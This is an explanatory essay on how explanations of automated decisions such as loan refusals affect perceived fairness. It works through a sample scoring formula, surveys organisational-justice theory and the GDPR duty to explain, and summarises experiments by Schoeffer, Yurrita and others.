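# Explanations, Perceived Fairness and the Legal Duty to Explain Algorithmic Decisions

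## What are explanations, perceived fairness and automated decisions?

An automated decision is a decision that a computer system makes about a person, who is called the decision subject. Lenders use such systems to approve or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums and employers to screen job applications. An explanation is what the organisation tells the decision subject about how or why the system reached its result, and it may be a single sentence or a full account of the method. Psychologists study whether explanations make decisions seem fairer, and lawyers study what organisations must explain. The two fields have become more closely connected since the European Union included a duty to explain some automated decisions in its data protection rules.

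Take an imaginary lender that scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 300 + 2 × income − 4 × debt + 10 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. The lender's computer approves every application that scores 400 or more and refuses the rest, and no employee looks at the file. One applicant earns €40,000 a year, owes €10,000 and has spent three years in the same job. The applicant scores 300 + 80 − 40 + 30 = 370 points, so the computer refuses the loan.

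### What the lender could write to the applicant

The lender has a wide choice of notices. Each of these would follow the sentence "We have refused your application for a loan."

| Form of explanation | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| No reason | (Nothing further.) |
| Empty reason | Your application does not qualify under our rules. |
| General rule | We give every applicant 300 points, add 2 for each €1,000 of yearly income, subtract 4 for each €1,000 of debt and add 10 for each year in the current job. We lend to applicants with 400 points or more. |
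| Factors used, with values | We considered your income (€40,000), your debt (€10,000) and your time in your current job (3 years). |
| Feature attribution | You scored 370 and our average applicant scores 408. Compared with that applicant, your income lowered your score by 10 points, your debt by 8 and your time in your job by 20. |
| Counterfactual | If your income had been €55,000 and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. |
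| Similar past case | An earlier applicant with an income of €42,000, debt of €11,000 and three years in the job also scored 370, and we refused that loan too. |
| Statistics on similar people | We refuse 70% of applicants aged 25 to 34 who earn between €35,000 and €45,000. |

The empty reason is phrased as an explanation but adds no information, because the applicant could already guess that the lender had rules and that the application did not meet them.

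The formula has only three terms, so the general rule is a complete explanation, and the applicant can redo the sum by hand. Few lenders that use machine learning could give a rule this short. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables. A lender can instead give a rule that covers only the case at hand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which showed experts sample explanations to find out what European law requires of such explanations, includes a rule of this kind for a credit decision. It has five conditions, among them a checking-account value of at most 0.16 and a savings-account value of at most 0.33, and an applicant is unlikely to recognise their own bank balance in those numbers.

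A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) call this input influence in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. In the loan case, the average applicant earns €45,000, owes €8,000 and has five years in the job. Each number in the notice is the applicant's gap from that average multiplied by the weight in the formula. The three numbers add up to −38, the difference between the average applicant's score of 408 and this applicant's 370. Complex models need more elaborate methods. The numbers also depend on the comparison. Compared with someone who has the same income and debt but six years in the job, and who would score exactly 400, the applicant loses all 30 points on job tenure. An attribution also doesn't show what change would have been enough. Job tenure lowered the score most, but an average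 five years in the job would have raised it only to 390.

Counterfactual explanations address that gap by stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant. Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

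"As little as possible" can be measured in more than one way. Our applicant would also have succeeded with debt of €2,500, with six years in the job, or with an income of €45,000 and debt of €5,000 together. The change in debt is smaller than the change in income in euros (€7,500 against €15,000) but larger as a proportion (75% against 37.5%). Wachter and colleagues do not settle on a measure, so whoever writes the notice decides which of these changes the applicant hears about. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one.

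The last two forms in the table describe other people instead of how the system works. In a sample case by Binns and colleagues, a car insurer tells a driver named Sarah about an earlier customer, Claire, who was of similar age, drove a similar distance and had one accident in the following year. Sarah has to guess which of the similarities affected the decision. Demographic statistics can be even less connected to the decision. In the loan case, the lender's figure for people aged 25 to 34 might be true, but the formula does not use age, so the notice would be low in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes another form, a certification-based style, in which the organisation reports the findings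 of an audit of the system.

An organisation can combine several forms of explanation in one notice. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, built a loan system from a public data set of home-loan decisions and wrote notices for applicants it turned down. The longest sample notice lists eleven factors with their values, including an income of $3,069 a month, a loan of $71,000 over 480 months and a good credit history. It then ranks the factors by their importance to the model and ends with three counterfactuals: a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in a rural area.

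Credit history ranks first of the eleven factors, but this applicant's was good, so it is unlikely to explain the refusal. The loan term ranks ninth, yet shortening it alone would have led to approval. An applicant could easily confuse the ranking, which describes the model across all applicants, with an attribution, which describes a single result.

The best notice depends on what the applicant wants it for. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Suppose the lender's records show that the applicant owes €10,000, but the true debt is €2,000. The correct score is 402, and the lender should have approved the loan. An applicant who sees the factors with their values, or who works through the general rule with their own figures, will spot the mistake. The counterfactual about income,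 although accurate for the data on file, would leave the mistake hidden, and the applicant would look for a better-paid job.

### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or process to be, whether or not it is actually fair. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, and many of the questions come from studies of how employees judge their employers. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), traces how that field came to divide fairness into four facets. The earliest researchers looked only at outcomes, and held that people compare their own contributions and rewards with those of others. In the 1970s, researchers studying legal disputes added procedure, because litigants judge the hearing as well as the verdict and regard the hearing as fair when they can put their own case. Later researchers studying recruitment looked at the conduct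 of the people in charge, which by 1993 had been divided into respectful treatment and honest, adequate justification. In 2001, Colquitt published a scale with separate questions for all four facets.

Researchers have since adapted those questions to decisions made by computers. The table gives a sample question for each facet and one for overall fairness, which is a single general judgement.

| Facet | What people judge | Sample item |
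|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | Whether the person deserved the outcome, or the organisation allocated it fairly | "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour" |
| Procedural fairness | Whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate, correctable and open to the person's own input | "Those procedures are free of bias" |
| Interpersonal fairness | Whether the decision-maker showed the person respect | Did the decision-maker treat you with respect? |
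| Informational fairness | Whether the person received adequate, candid and understandable information about the decision and how it came about | "The automated decision system explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" |
| Overall fairness | How fair the decision or process was, all in all | "Overall, the applying individual is treated fairly by the automated decision system" |

The distributive item is from Binns and colleagues. The procedural, informational and overall items are from Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers usually average the items when a facet has several. The question about respect follows the older scale for human decision-makers, because this facet is hard to apply to machines. When Binns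 and colleagues tested Colquitt's questions, people found some of them hard to apply to a computer, and the team left interpersonal fairness out.

A refused applicant can rate each facet of fairness differently. Someone who has never missed a payment may think the refusal undeserved and still agree that the lender applied its formula consistently and explained it well. A high score for informational fairness means that people feel well informed, but they may still disapprove. In one informational item, Schoeffer and colleagues ask people whether they learned enough to tell if the procedures were fair. An applicant who has read the general rule can strongly agree that they did, and then conclude that ten points for every year in the same job is unfair to anyone who has recently changed employer.

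People who rate one facet highly tend to rate the others highly too. Colquitt puts the correlations between facets mostly in the range from the 0.40s to the 0.60s. Studies also label and measure the facets differently, so two that both report "procedural fairness" may have measured rather different things. Schoeffer and colleagues count the overall item in the table among their procedural ones. They use five items for informational fairness, while Binns and colleagues use a single statement about understanding the process. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and found that some computer scientists take procedural fairness to mean only the choice of input data, whereas social scientists usually include things like consistency and the possibility of revoking a decision.

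Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Colquitt et al. (2015) observe that the 2001 scale measures how far decision-makers followed the rules of fairness but not how far they broke them, so a low score for candour could come from someone who was told very little or from someone who was lied to. The respondents are also often not the subjects of the decision. The phrase "the applying individual" shows that they are reading about a stranger's refusal and have no loan of their own at stake.

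### Perceived and actual fairness

A questionnaire can show that people think a decision is fair, but showing that it was fair requires a standard and evidence about the system and its results. Starke and colleagues cite a survey of more than twenty formal definitions of fairness, which fall into three groups. Statistical definitions compare a system's predictions and errors across groups of people. Similarity-based definitions require that similar individuals receive similar treatment. Causal definitions examine how much an attribute such as gender affects the result. Many of these definitions are incompatible, so a decision can be fair under one and unfair under another.

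For example, the loan formula gives identical scores to any two applicants with the same income, debt and job tenure, which satisfies one version of the similarity standard. But suppose that female applicants repay as reliably as men and have, on average, two years less in their current job because more of them took time out to raise children. The formula then takes 20 points off the average woman's score for something that has no bearing on whether she will repay. That looks unfair on a statistical standard. None of the notices that describe the formula or the applicant's own figures would reveal it, because they don't mention gender. An applicant could read the clearest of these notices, find the process objective and the explanation thorough, and rate the system highly even though it works against her.

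A defensible system can also seem unfair. If a lender uses accurate data and a sound formula, and applies it to everyone alike, but gives no reasons for its refusals, some applicants will suspect prejudice. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, this kind of mismatch can arise because people hold a different idea of fairness from the one built into the system, or because they lack the means to assess the system at all. An explanation can help people assess the system, but it may make matters worse when they disagree with its idea of fairness, since an applicant who objects to counting job tenure cannot object until they learn that the lender counts it.

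Perceived and actual fairness are not entirely separate. Schoeffer and colleagues doubt that a system can be truly fair if it meets a statistical standard but leaves decision subjects uninformed. If they are right, informing people properly is part of treating them fairly, and one can ask whether the information was true and adequate as well as whether it seemed so to them.

This distinction matters legally because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, broadly those that a system takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The phrase does not specify which notice a lender should send. Lawyers needed an account of what makes information meaningful to the person who receives it, and psychologists had spent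 decades on a similar question about human decision-makers. Binns and colleagues connect the two, arguing that a duty to explain should promote informational fairness, which helps people assess the procedure and may in turn affect how they see the outcome. On that reasoning, questionnaires could help to test whether an explanation serves the law's purpose. But people can be satisfied for bad reasons. The Court of Justice of the EU has since held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and an applicant who is content with a notice that conceals the wrong debt figure is in no position to do so. Binns and colleagues also warn of explanation styles that artificially inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases.

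## Why would an explanation make a decision seem fairer?

Most of the theory comes from studies of how people judge human authorities, such as courts and managers. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) traces the work on procedure to Thibaut and Walker's 1975 report on how disputants react to legal proceedings. Thibaut and Walker divided a dispute into a process stage, in which the parties present their arguments, and a decision stage, in which a third party rules. Disputants were willing to give up control over the ruling as long as they controlled how they presented their case and had enough time to present it. Psychologists call this the voice effect, and it is among the most replicated findings in the field. The applicant in the loan example has almost no voice, because the formula accepts only three numbers.

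In 1980 Leventhal extended the idea beyond legal disputes and proposed six rules for a fair procedure. It should be consistent, unbiased, accurate and open to correction, take input from the people affected, and meet prevailing ethical standards. Questionnaires on procedural fairness still include the first five. Outsiders can seldom see whether an organisation follows these rules.

In 1986, Bies and Moag added the conduct of decision-makers to the factors that affect perceived fairness. Greenberg divided this conduct into respect and information in 1993. He proposed that respect mainly changes how people react to the outcome, because sensitive treatment makes a bad result easier to accept. He thought information mainly changes how they react to the procedure, because they need it to evaluate how the procedure works.

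Researchers disagreed about whether these were separate kinds of fairness. Bies himself had withdrawn the claim by 1990, and many studies later mixed procedure, respect and explanation in a single scale. Colquitt tested the question when he built his 2001 questionnaire. A model with four separate kinds of fairness fitted people's answers best in both a university and a field setting, and the four kinds predicted different reactions.

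### Four routes from explanation to fairness

Employees often know little about how their organisation makes decisions. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) point out in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, a review of two decades of research, that an explanation may therefore be employees' main evidence, and sometimes their only evidence. The literature contains at least four accounts of how employees use this evidence.

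The simplest account is that an explanation lets people check the process. An applicant who reads the lender's general rule can see that everyone faces the same formula, and can redo the calculation. On this account, the explanation raises perceived fairness only if the process passes the check, so the effect depends on the process as much as on the wording.

A second account is that explaining a decision to someone shows respect, whatever the explanation contains. Greenberg's experiments in the early 1990s give this some support. Explanations worked better when they were detailed and when the person giving them showed concern for the recipient, and the two effects added together. If people wanted only information, concern should have made no difference.

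The third account is that people often cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy, so they rely on whatever signs of fairness they can find, such as an explanation. An explanation should therefore matter most to people who are very uncertain. A 1990 study by Brockner and colleagues of employees who had kept their jobs after a layoff fits this account. The managers' explanation had more influence when employees were more uncertain about the layoff. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues also found that informational fairness was the strongest predictor of how people evaluated authorities, both their supervisors and management in general.

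In Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a bad outcome when they can imagine a better one under different procedures. In experiments in the 1980s, Folger and his colleagues found that a credible explanation reduced anger among participants who could imagine having done better under another procedure. Folger and Cropanzano later expanded this into fairness theory, in which people ask whether they would have been better off otherwise, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently, and whether the decision-maker should have. Someone who answers yes to all three questions blames the decision-maker, and an explanation helps if it changes one of the answers.

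Counterfactual explanations are a difficult case for this theory. If a lender tells an applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of €55,000, the applicant can easily imagine a better outcome. But the explanation attributes the difference to the applicant's income and doesn't mention the lender's choice of formula, so the applicant may be disappointed without blaming the lender.

The four accounts have different implications for adequate, empty and unwelcome explanations. Suppose the first applicant reads the general rule and finds it reasonable, the second receives only the sentence "Your application does not qualify under our rules," and the third reads the general rule and objects to the points for job tenure.

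| Route | Adequate explanation | Empty explanation | Unwelcome explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the process | Seems fairer, because the process passes the check | No change, because there is nothing to check | Seems less fair, because the process fails the check |
| Respect | Seems fairer | Slightly fairer if the wording is polite, less fair if it feels like a brush-off | Seems fairer, because the lender was candid |
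| Trust under uncertainty | Seems fairer, especially to applicants who knew little about the lender | No change, or less fair if the lender seems to be hiding something | Seems less fair if it confirms a suspicion |
| Imagined alternatives | Seems fairer if the applicant concludes that the lender could not or should not have acted differently | No change, because a better outcome is as easy to imagine as before | Seems less fair, because the applicant can now picture a formula without job tenure |

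The unwelcome explanation would be the best test, since only the respect account implies that it should help. But Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that few researchers have studied the underlying psychology, and that several theories can explain the same results. There is better evidence on empty explanations. In a 2004 study, Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people a bad outcome together with a polite message or an apology that had no real content. These people saw more unfairness, and more intent to manipulate them, than people who received no message. Courtesy alone therefore does not seem to be enough, and it can make a decision seem less fair.

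### What happens when human decision-makers explain themselves

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined 54 independent samples in *To Justify or Excuse?*, the main quantitative review. They found that explanations strongly affected judgements of fairness, and also affected cooperation (such as motivation and performance), retaliation (such as theft, complaints and anger) and withdrawal (such as absence and resignation).

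Excuses worked better than justifications, as Shaw and his co-authors had predicted from fairness theory. In this literature, people who give an excuse admit that the event was bad but deny responsibility for it, while people who give a justification accept responsibility but deny that the event was as bad as it looks. A lender gives an excuse if it says that new banking rules forced it to refuse a loan, and a justification if it says that the refusal protects the applicant from debts they could not repay. One plausible reason for the result is that a believable excuse convinces the recipient that the decision-maker could not have acted differently, whereas a justification depends on the recipient accepting the decision-maker's values. If so, a lender might benefit from blaming its computer, even though "the system refused your application" gives the applicant no reasons.

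Excuses do not always work best. In a 1996 study of company replies to customer complaints, Conlon and Murray found that customers reacted better when the company accepted responsibility, through an apology or a justification, than when it denied responsibility. They suggest that people who complain have already decided who is to blame, which may also be true of an applicant who writes to ask why the lender refused them. Excuses can also harm the person who makes them. Bobocel and colleagues found in 1998 that people who imagined a manager refusing their request considered him more likeable but a weaker leader when he shifted responsibility to others.

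Shaw and his co-authors looked separately at whether anyone gave an explanation and whether it was adequate. In some experiments, simply giving an explanation had an effect. In 1987 Bies and Shapiro had MBA students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and those who also read an excuse for it rated him fairer than those who did not. But Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a consensus that an explanation works only if the recipient finds it adequate and sincere. An inadequate explanation can do harm. In 1996 Bobocel and Farrell found that a poor excuse for a diversity policy made observers see more unfairness than no explanation did.

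The medium may matter too. Shapiro and colleagues found in 1994 that an explanation's features affected its perceived adequacy more when people heard it than when they read it. The researchers had expected this because tone and other cues help listeners judge sincerity. A standard letter from an automated lender has none of those cues, so its content probably matters more.

Explanations had larger effects after unfavourable outcomes, presumably because people more often ask why when something has gone wrong. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) make the broader claim that the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is, and vice versa. Bobocel and Zdaniuk caution that the meta-analysis appears to have combined studies of how favourable an outcome was with studies of how severe it was. This makes it hard to say whether a small refusal would produce the same effect as a ruinous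 one. Several individual studies found that explanations also improved ratings of the process after good outcomes.

In several studies, rejected job applicants who received an adequate explanation were less confident in their own abilities afterward. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that people who think the selection was fair are more likely to attribute the rejection to themselves.

### From fairness theory to a legal duty

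Binns and colleagues base their case for a duty to explain on this literature. They argue that informational fairness affects how people judge the procedure, which in turn affects how they judge the outcome.

The facets are certainly related. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues pooled 183 studies from 1975 to 1999 and obtained these average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

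| Facets compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Informational and interpersonal | 0.57 |
| Interpersonal and procedural | 0.56 |
| Informational and procedural | 0.51 |
| Distributive and procedural | 0.48 |
| Informational and distributive | 0.39 |
| Interpersonal and distributive | 0.38 |

Procedural fairness here means a direct rating of how fair the procedure was. The correlations for the two links in the argument are 0.51 and 0.48. If information affected judgements of the outcome only through judgements of the procedure, and nothing else connected the three, informational and distributive fairness should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.48, or 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.39. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that something besides this chain connects the three types of fairness.

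Explanations and perceived fairness could be correlated for at least two reasons even if explanations don't make decisions seem fairer. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues warn that many of the correlations may be inflated because the same person supplied both ratings. Someone who likes their employer may give high marks for everything. Causation can also run backwards, because people judge a procedure more favourably when it gives them a fair or favourable result. An applicant who gets the loan may rate a thin explanation as thorough. A law that changes only the explanation would not make decisions seem fairer through either effect.

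The researchers also tested how much each facet adds once the others are taken into account. Voice and Leventhal's rules together accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings of procedural fairness. Adding interpersonal and informational fairness raised this to 53%, and most of the increase came from interpersonal fairness. With the other measures held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on informational fairness rated the procedure only 0.11 standard deviations higher. Holding distributive fairness constant as well reduced the figure to 0.07, which the researchers regard as too small to matter in practice.

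The small figure is weaker evidence against the legal argument than it seems. If explanations work by showing people that an organisation follows Leventhal's rules, then controlling for their view of those rules removes most of the effect. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues offer a similar interpretation. But the figure would also be small if explanations had no effect on judgements of the procedure, and correlations alone cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

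Experiments are more informative, because the researcher decides who receives an explanation. The experiments on managers show that explanations can cause people to see a decision as fairer, but most tested excuses and justifications, which people offer to defend themselves. A law might instead require a list of factors or a description of a formula, which need not include any defense of the decision. The respect account is also harder to apply to a compulsory notice, since an applicant who knows that the lender had to send it may not take the explanation as a courtesy.

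Binns and colleagues write of helping people to *assess* the procedure, and an applicant who assesses the loan formula may reject it. That outcome would satisfy a law meant to let people judge for themselves, but not one meant to raise perceived fairness. Ratings can't distinguish informed approval from misplaced approval unless researchers also check whether the explanation was true, and Binns and colleagues set the question of faithfulness aside in their experiments.

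Explaining an algorithmic decision may not make the procedure behind it seem fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested a loan scenario on 267 people. Explanations raised informational fairness, but the right to contest the decision, not the explanations, raised procedural fairness.

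## How much do explanations raise informational and overall fairness?

Explanations make people feel considerably better informed about an automated decision. Their effect on overall fairness seems smaller, and researchers have tested it less directly. The most detailed figures come from two experiments on refused loans, one by Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) and one by Yurrita and colleagues (2023) that built on it.

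### Four amounts of information

Schoeffer and colleagues recruited 401 people on Prolific, a paid research platform, and 397 passed the attention checks. Their average age was just under 26, and 46% were students. Each participant read about two applicants whom a finance company had refused a home loan. The refusals came from the loan system described earlier. The team had trained it on part of a set of 480 past applications, and it predicted about 80% of outcomes correctly.

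The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four notices. Each longer notice kept all the content of the next shortest one and added something, so a difference between the groups that received those two notices should show the effect of the addition.

| Notice | Informational fairness (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Did not ask for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
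| Factor list: the eleven factors with the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Ranked list: the factors, plus their order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Full notice: the ranked list, plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

The last column includes both people who wrote that they had enough information to judge the procedures and people who left the question blank. It probably overstates how many were satisfied, since some people skip any question that requires typing.

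Informational fairness was rated 0.97 points higher with the full notice than with the bare refusal. The difference is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average). A randomly chosen reader of the full notice would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the bare refusal about three times in four.

Informational fairness scores differed significantly between every pair of notices except the bare refusal and the factor list, meaning that gaps that large would be unlikely if the notices had no effect. The factor list scored 0.22 points higher than the bare refusal, but with about 100 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about half a point. The written answers suggest that the list did help, because far fewer people who received it asked for more information.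 But participants also asked why the company considered these factors and not others, and how much each one counted.

Another reason to be careful with this comparison is that the bare refusal did not mention that a computer had made the decision, while the other three notices did. People who received the factor list therefore also learned that the decision was automated, and if some of them disliked this, it may have cancelled part of the list's benefit. The published questions also ask about "the automated decision system", which the bare refusal never mentions. Comparisons among the three longer notices avoid this problem, and there informational fairness still rose by 0.75 points, from 2.93 to 3.68.

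### Feeling informed and trusting the system

Ratings of trustworthiness also rose, but only by 0.50 points from the shortest notice to the longest. No single addition to the notice raised them significantly, although adding the ranking came close to doing so.

The team then fitted a path model, which estimates several relationships at once and shows whether one variable might act through another. The model treats the four notices as equal steps on a scale. Each step up in information went with 0.37 more points of informational fairness, and each point of informational fairness went with 0.78 more points of trustworthiness. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the change in trust that runs through feeling informed:

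- Indirect effect of one step: 0.37 × 0.78 ≈ 0.29
- Direct effect of one step: −0.09
- Total effect of one step: 0.29 − 0.09 = 0.20

Three steps should therefore raise trustworthiness by about 0.6 points, which is close to the actual 0.50.

The direct effect is small but statistically significant. It means that among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more information trusted the system slightly less. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that the explanations revealed things people disliked. The model used gender and marital status, and many participants objected to both. In 72% of the comments on inappropriate factors, participants called a factor irrelevant to whether someone would repay, and in 28% they called its use morally wrong.

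The 0.78 deserves less confidence than the 0.37. The team assigned the notices at random, so the notices probably caused the change in informational fairness. The 0.78 is a correlation between two ratings by the same person, so it has the same weaknesses as the workplace correlations. The wording of the questions also makes the two ratings likely to move together. Several of the trust items begin with phrases such as "Given the provided explanations" or "Based on my understanding of the decision-making procedures", so a person who felt uninformed would struggle to agree with them.

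Trust also differs from overall fairness. The team deliberately asked people only whether they had received enough information to judge if the decision or the procedure was fair, not whether they thought it was fair.

### Explanations, appeals and human oversight

Yurrita and colleagues asked about overall fairness. They registered their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data, so that they could not choose the analysis with the most attractive result. They recruited 279 people on Prolific and kept the 267 who met their attention requirement. Every participant read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan. The team varied four features of the story to create 24 scenarios (2 × 2 × 3 × 2).

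| Feature | Versions | Main result | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Factors only; factors with weights and three counterfactuals | Raised informational fairness | 0.22 |
| Right to contest | None; new information to the same system; fresh decision by a human | Raised procedural fairness | 0.14 |
| Human oversight | None; an employee decides when the system is unsure | No detectable effect on procedural fairness | Below 0.01 |
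| Stakes | Home loan; holiday loan | Did not change the effects of the other features | Below 0.01 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with one feature, after excluding the variation associated with the others. By this measure, whether Kim received an explanation accounted for 22% of the variation in informational fairness. Most of the rest came from differences between participants who had read similar stories. With two groups of about equal size, a value of 0.22 means that their average ratings differ by roughly one standard deviation.

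In the second experiment, the group without an explanation still saw the ten pieces of information the bank had requested from Kim, so it is comparable to the group that received the factor list in the first experiment. There, moving from the factor list to the full notice raised informational fairness by about 0.7 standard deviations. The second experiment confirmed this result with a somewhat larger effect. It also left out gender and marital status, so the benefit did not depend on a model that used them.

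Only about 11 people read each of the 24 scenarios, too few to compare individual scenarios usefully. The test of explanations is much stronger because it compares all 134 people who saw an explanation with all 133 who did not. The team was testing eleven hypotheses, so it divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by eleven and accepted a result only if its *p*-value was below 0.0045. The *p*-values for the effects of explanations and of the right to contest were both well below this threshold.

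The two kinds of appeal did about equally well, even though only one promised a human reviewer. Human oversight of the original decision made no difference. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. But the oversight was limited to an employee who became involved only when the system had low confidence in its answer. Of the 267 participants, 75 wrote that they wanted more human involvement, including some who had read about the employee.

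The team also looked at individual questions about informational fairness, although it had not registered these analyses in advance. The explanations had their largest effect on whether people called the information thorough (partial eta squared of 0.29), and smaller effects on whether it seemed tailored to Kim (0.15) and reasonable (0.14). The smallest effect (0.07) was on whether people thought the information would help Kim understand how the bank had made the decision.

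Some of the increase in thoroughness was almost automatic, because anyone who noticed that one notice contained more than a list of factors could call it more thorough. Understanding is a more demanding test. The right to contest shows a similar pattern. It had a very large effect (0.46) on ratings of whether the decision could be corrected, but that question nearly repeats what participants had just read. Average ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process stayed negative even with an appeal, rising from −1.84 without one to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

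### From informational to overall fairness

Participants also rated overall fairness on a single seven-point question. Yurrita and colleagues used a regression to estimate how this rating changed with each of several variables when the others stayed the same. The coefficient was 0.27 for informational fairness and 0.87 for procedural fairness. This means that among people who gave the procedure the same rating, those who rated informational fairness one point higher rated overall fairness about 0.27 points higher.

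These figures must be in scale points. People who rate one kind of fairness highly tend to rate the other highly too, so if the figures were in standard deviations, the two kinds together would account for at least 0.27² + 0.87², or about 83%, of the variation in overall fairness. But they accounted for 46%. Some of the rest may come from judgements about whether Kim deserved the outcome, which the experiment didn't measure.

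Together, the two experiments give a rough estimate of how much an explanation might raise overall fairness. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, the full notice scored 0.75 points higher than the factor list on a scale whose ends are four points apart, equivalent to about 1.1 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Multiplying that by 0.27 gives a rise of about 0.3 points in overall fairness. On this estimate, an explanation can make people feel much better informed but raise their overall judgement of fairness only slightly.

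The estimate could be too high. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, so the 0.27 may partly reflect the effect of overall fairness on informational fairness. Giving people more information would then raise overall fairness by less than 0.3 points.

The estimate could also be too low, because the regression holds procedural fairness constant and so misses any effect that explanations have by improving people's view of the procedure. There is some sign of such an effect, since participants who saw an explanation were more likely to think the bank treated all customers consistently, perhaps because the weights suggested a standard formula. But consistency was only one of seven questions on procedural fairness, and the team reports no significant effect of explanations on the average of the seven.

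A direct test would avoid both problems by comparing the overall fairness ratings of the 134 people who saw an explanation with those of the 133 who did not. The team had the data for this comparison but does not report it. It found that explanations raise informational fairness and that people who feel well informed also tend to see the decision as fairer overall, but it did not show that explanations raise overall fairness. Even the direct test might miss such an effect, because groups of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about a third of a standard deviation or more. On a seven-point question, that is often around half a point, and the effect estimated above is only 0.3 points.

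### Direct tests of fairness judgements

A much larger experiment did compare fairness ratings with and without reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas matching the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's programme. Some participants read that a person had decided, and others that a computer had. Participants were given anything from no reasons to an account of how the rules applied to the individual case.

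Reasons specific to the individual case made decisions seem fairer than no reasons did, whether a person or a computer had decided. The effect was larger for automated decisions. People generally rated the human decisions as fairer, but individual reasons narrowed that gap and in some cases effectively closed it. This is better evidence on overall fairness than the 0.27, because the researchers assigned the reasons at random and compared the fairness ratings directly, rather than correlating two ratings by the same person.

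*Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for job rejections. The study presented 921 people with scenarios in which a job applicant received a rejection letter, either with or without an explanation that compared the applicant with other candidates on objective criteria. The explanation made both the outcome and the process seem fairer and raised ratings of how respectfully the company had treated the applicant. It had these effects whether an AI or a human recruiter made the decision.

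The effect on process fairness seems to conflict with the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, where explanations had no significant effect on the average procedural rating. Differences between the comparison groups may account for some of this conflict. Participants in the loan experiment always knew which information the bank had used, whereas the rejected job applicants in the comparison group received no explanation. The improvement in perceived treatment fits the view that explanations convey respect, although people who liked the letter may have given higher ratings on every measure.

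In a study of 929 people, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found evidence against a general effect of transparency on fairness judgements. Whether the outcome was favourable mattered most.

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a fictional case, but Piercy and Baumler came a little closer to a real one. The University of Kansas reports in *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* that the pair put nearly 250 people through an online job application and then accepted or rejected them for a role they wanted. The researchers advise employers against trying to convince applicants that an AI is unbiased, because applicants will not believe it and may resent it. Such an assurance gives no reason for the decision, so the finding doesn't contradict the results for explanations of individual cases.

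*Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on actual $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They overrode the AI's recommendations more often when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers who were female or not white. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. The experiment did not measure how fair the borrowers thought the decisions were.

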